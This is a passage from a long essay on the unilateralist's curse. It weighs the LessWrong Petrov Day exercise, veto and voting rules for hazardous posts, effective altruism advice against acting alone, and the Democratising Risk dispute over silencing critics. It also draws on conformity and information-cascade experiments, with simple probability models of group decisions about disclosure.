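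The events of 2020 support the critics, because the one code-holder who took down the site was too willing to comply. He acted on an official-looking message that the site would go down unless enough people entered their codes. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post observed that the trick had brought the exercise closer to Petrov's situation, with an urgent warning that looked genuine, a few clues that it wasn't, and little time to decide.

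Another critic asked whether anyone should admire Petrov's decision. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors, who could, would probably have checked other sensors first. If the attack had been real, he would have withheld the warning from them on a hunch.

In the model's terms, Petrov could spoil an action. A launch in response to his system's warning required him to raise the alarm and his superiors to act on it, so he could prevent it alone. Under the principle of conformity, people in that position should also doubt themselves. But a mistaken nuclear launch would have killed millions of people, while retaliation could not have undone a real attack. Because the mistakes were so unequal, stopping the process required much weaker evidence than starting it, and the case for Petrov's choice would hold even if he had been wrong.

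Petrov could also have reported the alarm along with his doubts and let his superiors decide. That would have been closer to sharing information, the first remedy in the 2016 article, but superiors with only minutes to act might have trusted the warning system more than him. One LessWrong user argued that Petrov did much the same by reporting a false alarm, because he was telling his superiors what he believed.

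Pace, who also ran the first year's event, accepted much of the criticism when he replied to it in 2019. He wrote that attempts to lift the curse can very easily "enforce dangerous conformity", and that people must be able to refuse an instruction even under threat of immediate social punishment. He thought that most people conform too much, but that a few unilateralists had done disproportionate harm. He was unsure how the two harms compared, since failures caused by conformity often go unnoticed.

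His colleague Oliver Habryka later decided that "unilateral action" was a confusing name for what participants practised in the exercise. He preferred to describe it as receiving a purely destructive power and using it responsibly. This is more accurate, and it mostly separates the exercise from the curse, because nobody needs to consult others or raise their threshold for acting to decide whether to use a purely destructive power. Disclosure is harder to judge with an airborne virus or an AI model because it might also do good.

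Ruby proposed a rule that fits both Petrov and the button, under which people may rely on their own judgement to avoid a destructive action but not to take one. Ruby thought staff had been right in 2019 to design the exercise without consulting the community, because otherwise nobody would try anything ambitious. By 2021 Ruby also thought it fair to complain that the organisers were deciding for everybody what counted as good behaviour, and that people who objected to the ritual had no good way to refuse. The 2024 game included only people who had opted in.

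Ruby's rule works when it is clear which option is destructive. A scientist who has found that an existing vaccine doesn't work might cause panic by publishing or deaths by staying silent. Under the rule, she could stay silent on her own judgement, and she would need agreement before publishing only if somebody had already classed publishing as destructive.

### Who may call a post hazardous

In March 2020, LessWrong users argued over a post about the credibility of the CDC's statements on the new coronavirus. The argument prompted another user to write that a heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. A "heckler's veto" usually means silencing a speaker by being loudly offended, but the user meant stopping a post by calling it hazardous. The user had seen people use the curse to justify censorship, suspected that some of them were protecting an interest group, and went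 back to the paper that coined "unilateralist's curse" to see what it supported.

The writer's argument rests on the spoiler cases in that paper. If any member of a panel of pre-readers can block a post, a member who blocks one that the others think is fine is acting alone, just like a person who publishes a post that others think is harmful. The member who most overestimates the danger then decides what everyone else may read. The same thing happens on a larger scale if authors withdraw a post whenever any reader calls it hazardous. If each of 1,000 readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly calling a harmless post hazardous, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

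A commenter objected that this was hardly a new view of the problem, since the original paper discusses spoilers prominently. The commenter also thought that pre-readers could still be useful if they voted. With three pre-readers and the usual error rate, letting any one of them veto would block a good post 40% of the time, while requiring a majority to veto would block it 7% of the time.

Another commenter noted that some vetoes don't really prevent anything. When a member of the UN Security Council vetoes an action, a group of countries can often act anyway. Likewise, an author can put a post that a forum rejects on a personal blog. The writer's argument applies most strongly where authors have agreed not to publish elsewhere, as they would under a norm of reaching consensus before disclosure.

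### Votes on posts as pooled judgement

The writer suggested that LessWrong already had a defence that needed no veto. Readers vote posts up or down, and the site shows unpopular ones to fewer people. If one user mistakenly thinks it would be good to publish someone's home address, most others will recognise the mistake and vote the post down. A dangerous post might still win approval, but the majority would then have made the mistake, so the curse wouldn't be the cause. The proposal works only if voting a post down is enough to prevent the harm.

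That assumption is the weakest part of the proposal, because people can only vote on a post after they have seen it. A hostile reader who has copied an address doesn't need the post to stay up. In 2020 LessWrong's front page had between 2,000 and 3,000 visitors on most days, so about 100 people could have seen a post that disappeared after an hour. The commenter who raised this problem still thought votes did a lot of good. Most mistakes on a forum are small, and people learn what not to post by watching the scores, but they can't learn this way when a disclosure is rare and irreversible.

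Voters can also miss a danger that only a specialist would recognise. By the formula that Shapley and Grofman proved, the vote of an expert who is right 95% of the time should have nearly fifteen times the weight of a vote from someone who is right 55% of the time. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of people with high karma, but karma measures what other users liked, and someone can earn it without knowing any virology. The expert could explain the danger to try to change others' votes. As a commenter pointed out, this would look much like an attempt at a heckler's veto. The explanation might also spread the dangerous information. Still, it would let others judge the expert's reasons and vote on those too.

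One reader doubted the idea because many online communities, such as those on Reddit, happily share dangerous information. The writer replied that this was a different and harder problem. Voting can correct independent errors but not a bias that the whole community shares. The reply is correct, but it limits what the voting system can achieve. A forum whose members admire bold criticism may approve a reckless post by a large majority, and a useful post may be rejected just as decisively if members fear information hazards. Public vote counts can add to the bias, because later voters see the score before they decide.

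Another commenter said the voting system works best if the voters are also the people who could have written the post. Suppose ten virologists know of a dangerous method and nine decide not to publish it. If the tenth posts it and several hundred programmers approve, the score doesn't reflect the other nine virologists' decisions.

### Thinking alone when speech is the action

A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* advised people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is another way to keep independent judgement without letting the most optimistic person decide. The commenter drew on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. When forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same conclusion, an observer should be more confident in it than any of them. Suppose four people, working from separate evidence, each think there is a 70% chance that a disclosure would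 do harm. If the starting odds were even, their combined evidence would raise the probability to 97%.

A group can only use this method if its members have seriously considered that the group might be wrong. The commenter was frustrated that people who worry about the curse tend to discourage that kind of dissent, and wanted to restrict actions but not thought or discussion.

This works well when people can discuss an action without taking it. Kaufman could argue for taking down LessWrong without taking it down, and the generals of 2024 exchanged about 4,000 words in their public channel without launching anything. But if the action is publishing a post, discussing it on the forum may amount to publishing it. People who have to keep their reasoning private can't find out where it is wrong, and others with the same mistaken idea can't learn from them.

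When someone in the same discussion named the printing press as an old technology that gave individuals great power, the reply was that a piece of writing does nothing until many readers accept it. That is roughly true of an argument. A post claiming that the CDC has misled the public can do harm if it is wrong, but it does so by persuading people, and other users can answer it before many are persuaded. Such posts count as thought, and people can debate them openly under the commenter's rule. Publishing a home address or a method for making a virus airborne is an action, because one hostile reader is enough to cause harm and no rebuttal makes the information less useful to him.

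Many posts contain both an argument and hazardous details. An article arguing that a laboratory's safety rules are inadequate, for example, might explain how to get around them. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the author can publish the argument and decide separately whether to publish the details. A few pre-readers could make that second decision by each writing down a judgement before hearing the others, and then voting. This keeps their errors more independent than a public score does, and nobody has a veto. The pre-readers have to see the hazardous material, which is a small risk if the details describe a gap in a laboratory's rules and a much larger one if they describe a way to make HIV airborne.

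## Effective altruism's advice against acting alone, and the charge that it silences critics

Advice to effective altruists about careers, grants and public statements also discusses the unilateralist's curse. The fullest version comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its article *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* retells the HIV story and tells readers what to do when colleagues object to a plan. The EA Forum's *Accidental harm* credits the article to Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel and dates it to October 2018, though the current text also covers later events.

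### What the advice adds to the 2016 article

80,000 Hours thinks accidental harm is most likely in "fragile fields", which are new, have no agreed experts and give people little feedback on whether they are succeeding. It considers global health relatively safe and AI policy possibly the riskiest field it recommends. This is close to Armstrong's view that the curse matters most where institutions are not ready to catch mistakes. But many of the harms it lists don't involve dangerous information. A public failure can damage a whole field's reputation, mediocre papers can put off promising students, and quarrels can make people unwilling to join.

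The article gives two different rules for handling disagreement. Where it explains the curse, it applies majority rule, telling readers not to act alone when most of their field would disagree. In its practical steps, it tells them to show the plan to informed people, try to agree on its value, and drop it if "a significant minority" still expects a significant negative impact. The voting norms that Bostrom and colleagues propose don't let a minority block a project in this way. However, the same passage says that a colleague who thinks a project useless, rather than harmful, is not much reason to stop.

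That qualification makes a large difference. Suppose somebody consults ten informed people, whose estimates have the same errors as in the earlier examples, and treats three of them as a significant minority. An adviser expects significant harm if her estimate is below −1. The table shows how often each rule goes wrong when the project's true value is +1 or −1.

| The project stops if | Good project dropped | Harmful project goes ahead |
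|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten think it harmful | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| At least three of ten think it harmful | 20% | 0.001% |
| At least three of ten think it significantly harmful | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Anyone thinks it harmful | 82% | almost never |

The third rule is closest to what 80,000 Hours recommends, and it rarely stops a good project. A reader who forgets the word "significant" will drop a good project one time in five, and one who gives in to any objection will drop it four times in five.

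Few people consult ten advisers. Someone who asks four friends may feel that a single objector is a significant minority, since one friend is a quarter of the group. If she counts any prediction of harm as an objection, she will drop a good project 50% of the time. If she counts only predictions of significant harm, she will drop it 9% of the time.

80,000 Hours expects that readers who are already cautious, and so need its advice least, will take it most to heart. It therefore tells people to form their own impressions before adjusting for what others think, and to feel free to hold unusual views in private discussions and small tests. It also tells them not to worry about objections from people who know nothing about the subject.

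Hornbein lists Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands, among the people who did good by acting alone, but the 80,000 Hours article uses him as a warning. His colleagues went along with him at first and infections fell, but after miscommunication and hospital politics they came to see him as a crank and gave up the practice. Thousands of patients died before researchers proved him right. On this account, Semmelweis was right to disagree, but he needed his colleagues' cooperation and lost it.

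The EA Forum entry on the curse describes a norm of deferring to other members' "beliefs or actions", which goes further than the 2016 article's "comply in action, defy in thought". If people defer in their beliefs as well as their actions, the group loses the independent estimates that make a vote worth holding.

An explainer on the same forum says readers can do what the group is doing. If nobody has published the genome of a certain virus, they shouldn't either. Another example is shouting from the mountaintops that AI is going to kill everyone. Anybody could do that, the explainer says, but the community had considered it and largely decided against it. MIRI's leaders later did something similar when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether or not the book has done good, anyone who took the earlier silence as settled would have been relying on a judgement that was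 about to change. The explainer at least advises people to find out why others are holding back, which would help them notice when the reason no longer applies.

A 2019 guide for effective altruists who want to influence government policy describes the curse as acting in a way that others avoid "because you underestimate a risk everyone else has considered". This definition assumes that the group is right. In the model, the others are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and in practice they may not have considered the risk at all. The guide's writer, who had seen both timid researchers and reckless campaigners, later added that always following the most risk-averse member of a group is not a good tactic either.

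The guide's main advice is more balanced than its definition. It advises researchers who are afraid to make policy suggestions to make them anyway, because officials hear from so many people that a bad idea from an unknown academic will probably have no effect. It advises campaigners with access to ministers to deliberate with others first. This fits the model fairly well, since a suggestion that somebody else must approve is not a unilateral action.

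Other parts of the movement have borrowed the argument. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies it to groups that campaign against mistreating AI systems that might have morally significant mental states. In its example, ten such organisations each judge difficult cases correctly 90% of the time. If each acts on its own judgement, at least one will go ahead with a harmful campaign 65% of the time. If each has a veto, they will block a helpful campaign equally often. A rule requiring six of the ten to agree would make either mistake less than 0.2% of the time, provided the organisations don't all get their views from the same few people.

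### The "bureaucrat's curse"

In 2022 one of effective altruism's founders wrote about how the movement should respond to its sudden wealth. He thought its members were generally too cautious, and he warned of a "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone has a veto and the most pessimistic person decides. He had seen people receive one strong objection to a plan and feel it would be irresponsible to go ahead, even when he thought they should. He had also seen people use the unilateralist's curse as an argument against competition, as if every organisation in the movement ought to be a monopoly.

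A commenter replied that the bureaucrat's curse is only a special case of the unilateralist's curse. The commenter is right, since the bureaucrat's curse is a spoiler case. The founder's remedy, following the median view, also matches the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose. He still felt the need for a new name, which suggests that many people had absorbed only the half of the argument that gives reasons not to act.

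Nobody in his example had a formal veto, yet one objection carried a lot of weight. His essay contains a possible explanation. People criticise a founder whose project goes wrong, but hardly anyone is criticised for failing to start an organisation that should have existed. Advisers face a similar imbalance. If an adviser wrongly objects, the project never happens and nobody discovers her mistake, but if she wrongly approves, she may share the blame. Her errors will then lean toward caution, whereas the model assumes no bias in either direction.

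The founder also thought that the harmful projects he had heard about came from people who were seeking power or didn't care what others thought, and rarely from people who worried about the curse. In his view, those who did worry tended to ask for feedback and change course. This was one person's impression, but if it is right, the advice mostly restrains people who would have listened anyway.

When he wrote, much of the movement's new money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and he thought the community was managing the risk of harm pretty well. FTX collapsed later that year, and its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was facing fraud charges by December. 80,000 Hours now uses FTX as its main example of how one failure can damage everyone associated with it. A norm of consulting colleagues gives little protection against fraud, because someone committing fraud has a strong reason not to consult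 them.

Another critic complained that the movement's leaders apply the advice unevenly. He said that he has to beware of the curse and build consensus before doing something risky on his own, while Open Philanthropy, a large funder, could give $30 million to OpenAI. The model applies to funders too, so if ten of them can each pay for a project, each should raise its threshold for funding it. A single dominant funder doesn't have this problem, but no other funder can correct its mistakes.

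The founder wanted more independent funders so that somebody with an unusual idea would have several chances to get support, but each new funder also gives a harmful project another chance. Splitting up a large funder therefore weakens the bureaucrat's curse and strengthens the unilateralist's curse. This tradeoff is more attractive for research and criticism, where most failures waste only the grant money, than for work on dangerous viruses.

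### *Democratising Risk*

Some critics make the more serious charge that the movement's dislike of acting alone keeps people from criticising it. The best-known case concerns *Democratising Risk*, a paper by two researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that the subject was vital but argued that existing approaches to it were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They called for more precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk, and room for people with different values. They also wanted the field to account for the dangers of exceptional measures people might take to prevent a catastrophe.

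In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Carla Zoe Cremer called the paper she wrote with Luke Kemp the most emotionally draining they had ever written. She said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of disagreements over whether it should be published. People also disagreed about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset.

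The unilateralist's curse is not among the disagreements she lists there. Somebody who urged them not to publish may have had it in mind, but may equally have been worried about their careers or a colleague's feelings. Her account is therefore evidence of pressure against publishing, but not that the argument from the curse caused it. The other harms on the 80,000 Hours list fit her description better. Someone who believes that quarrels and bad publicity can set back a fragile field already has a reason to discourage criticism, whether or not they accept the argument from the curse.

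Still, a colleague could easily have cited the curse against them, arguing that many people in the field could have written such a paper and none had, so perhaps the two authors were overestimating its value. Does the model support this argument?

The 2016 article doesn't exempt information that embarrasses institutions. One of its examples is a group of journalists who hold information of public interest that might harm particular people or organisations. But under the norms that Bostrom and colleagues propose, the voters by default would be the other journalists, not the organisation in the story. Likewise, the voters on a critique of existential risk studies would be the people who could have written one, and its targets would have a vote only if they were among those people.

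If a wider vote should include the criticised authors because the paper affects them, it should also include the rest of humanity, because decisions about existential risk affect everyone. This argument can't justify an electorate made up mainly of the field's leading figures.

The targets of a criticism also don't meet the model's main condition, that everybody cares only about the common good. Suppose that publishing a paper has a value of +1, and that three of the five people asked to approve it are its targets, whose discomfort makes them judge its value to be −1 on average. A majority vote will then suppress the paper 70% of the time, compared with 3.1% if nobody has a stake. The author would do much better to ask three uninvolved people, whose majority would suppress it only 6.8% of the time.

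Critics can be biased too. Somebody who has spent months on a paper, or feels badly treated by the people it criticizes, may overestimate what it will achieve. That is a reason to get a second opinion from someone other than those people. An uninvolved reader may be hard to find in a small field with few funders, since a colleague who depends on the same grants has something to lose. But many of the problems that Cremer and Kemp raise, such as how to define a risk or reason under uncertainty, also arise in other disciplines. A statistician or a philosopher of science with no ties to the field could judge whether the criticism was sound.

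The targets of a criticism can still correct errors before publication, as the editors of *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to do. An author who asks for corrections learns most of what the targets know without giving them a veto.

### When criticism gets called a hazard

Cremer proposed reforms including breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and paying for critical work. She also asked the movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". Bob Jacobs quotes her list in a 2025 essay, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, and concludes that effective altruists encourage criticism as long as it doesn't threaten the movement's financial or ideological foundations.

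Bostrom's definition of an information hazard makes the label easy to stretch, because a true report that a research institute wastes its money may well harm the institute. It may also harm the world if the institute was doing some good and loses donors. So a critic who insists that the paper is "not an infohazard" may be technically wrong under Bostrom's definition.

Asking what silence would protect is a better way to separate the two cases. Withholding the method for making HIV airborne protects the public from somebody who would use it, while withholding the report on the institute protects the institute from its donors, who would probably want to know. The donors might overreact, but the institute can answer the report and the donors can change their minds. Addressing the problems that Cremer and Kemp set out does not seem to require publishing a dangerous method.

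### Silence as evidence

Early in 2023, about ten effective altruists published a long anonymous critique of the movement. They reported that critics who contradicted orthodox positions outright risked being labelled as having the wrong values and poor reasoning. Some critics therefore asked naive questions instead of stating their objections, or added unnecessary caveats to the objections they did state.

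A researcher at one of the movement's main organisations disagreed and thought effective altruism was unusually open to criticism. The researcher asked which major critiques, apart from the case of Cremer and Kemp, had appeared under pseudonyms or had serious consequences for their writers. The anonymous group replied that a well-known researcher with orthodox views was not in the best position to judge, and that examples were bound to be scarce because people who fear the consequences don't publish.

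The researcher's question was fair, since a claim of suppression needs some evidence. But a community may have punished few critics either because it tolerates them or because its members are too frightened to speak. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) shows how the second can happen, using a mathematical model in which an authority watches a population and punishes dissent. Each person weighs the wish to speak against the risk of punishment. In the model, any population will censor itself completely if the policy is harsh enough, and the authority then never has to punish anyone.

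Charitable funders differ from police states, and nobody has shown that any funder in the movement set out to punish critics. The model is useful here only because it shows that counting punishments can't settle the dispute. Daymude and colleagues also found that people who are willing to bear punishment early can deter an authority from becoming harsher. If something similar is true of research communities, the first critics to publish make it easier for later critics to do so.

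The founder who warned of the bureaucrat's curse counted between three and five of the forum's ten most upvoted posts as critical or self-critical. This is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to criticism, though Jacobs could answer that popular critiques don't challenge the movement's foundations. As a counterexample, the anonymous group reported that a forum comment gave several well-evidenced reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, that readers heavily downvoted it, and that its author eventually deleted it. Votes are supposed to protect a forum from one person's mistake, but in this case they seem to have hidden a warning that readers needed.

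How the anonymous critique came about may be more informative than its examples. Its contributors say they each reached most of its points independently, some having become concerned as early as 2017, before learning in private conversations that others shared their concerns. If one of them had imagined a vote before speaking, she might have counted silent supporters as opponents, as Ellsberg could have done, and found another reason to keep quiet.

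Ten people who joined a project because they agreed with it can't show how widespread their views were. An anonymous survey would be a better test. So would sending reviewers the same critique under either a senior or a junior author's name, to see whether they judged it differently.

### Whether people already conform enough

If people are naturally inclined to go along with a group, they may not need the principle of conformity. Zach Freitas-Groff raised this possibility in a 2017 blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*. He contrasted Bostrom with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that conformity leads groups into colossally irrational decisions. Freitas-Groff suggested that a tendency to conform that looks excessive in a person thinking alone might be about right in a unilateralist situation. If so, people who also consciously followed the principle would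 conform too much. He didn't claim to know how much conformity was best. Bostrom and colleagues make a related concession about the deference of past scholars, but Freitas-Groff's suggestion is about human nature, so it would also apply today.

The classic evidence on conformity comes from experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. He seated a student among a group of actors and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone answered wrongly less than 1% of the time. But on 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students went along with them on about 37% of those rounds, although roughly a quarter of the students never did. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by about three quarters.

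Later work broadly supports him. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. Paying subjects for correct answers reduced it to 25%. When the group gave opinions on political statements, subjects conformed 38% of the time.

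Asch's result about the single ally is a problem for any norm that discourages the first dissenter. In a meeting where several people privately doubt a decision, one who speaks up can free the others to say what they think. If she stays silent out of respect for what she takes to be the majority view, the group may never find out that the decision lacked majority support.

Economists have studied a different reason for copying others, which is that others may know something you don't. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported an experiment with two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A carried one mark, and two-thirds of those in urn B carried another. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and subjects took turns privately drawing a ball from it and announcing which urn they thought it was. If the first two people guess A, the third should also guess A even if her own ball suggests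 B, because two draws outweigh one. Later subjects can then learn nothing about her ball from her guess, so they are in the same position she was. Economists call this an information cascade, and cascades formed in roughly three-quarters of the rounds where the draws made one possible.

If everybody reasons correctly and follows their own draw when the evidence is even, a long cascade will settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time, however many people join it. Fifty people who showed each other the balls they had drawn would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Fifty researchers who each decide not to publish because nobody else has may, like the people in the cascade, be relying on two or three early judgements.

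But when Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 of the urn experiments in 2010, he found that subjects usually stuck to their own draw even when following the others would have earned them more. On average, they went against their draw only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. This resembles the curse because people give too little weight to what others' choices reveal.

The two kinds of experiment are compatible because they isolate different motives. Asch's subjects learned nothing about the lines from the actors but felt uncomfortable disagreeing in front of a group. Anderson and Holt's subjects learned something useful from the earlier guesses and had little reason to feel embarrassed. The same scientist could wrongly stay silent in a meeting because her colleagues would disapprove, and then fail to ask why several competent laboratories had declined to publish the same result.

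These experiments did not measure how much experts conform when deciding whether to disclose something. The subjects were mostly students who did not depend on one another for jobs or grants, and the experimenters knew the right answer. Every subject also had to answer, so the experiments can't show how often people choose to say nothing. Experts might conform less than students because they are more confident in their own judgement, or more because disagreeing with longtime colleagues is riskier.

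Even if Asch's figures applied to experts, instinctive conformity would be a poor substitute for raising one's threshold. Suppose that three-quarters of the scientists in a group always go along with the others' silence and a quarter always follow their own estimate. With five scientists, a harmful result comes out 18% of the time and a good one stays secret 31% of the time. With the best raised threshold for five people, those rates fall to 8.0% and 5.1%. A scientist with a raised threshold still publishes when the benefit looks large enough, whereas an instinctive conformist keeps quiet however large it looks. With twenty scientists and the same share of conformists, a harmful result comes out 56% of the time because more people follow their own estimates.

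Freitas-Groff's suggestion also assumes that the group is holding back. People who conform by instinct do what those around them do, and in some fields that means publishing. When Leahy copied GPT-2 in 2019, he described a custom among AI researchers of publishing everything or facing ridicule. A researcher who wanted to fit in would have released the model.
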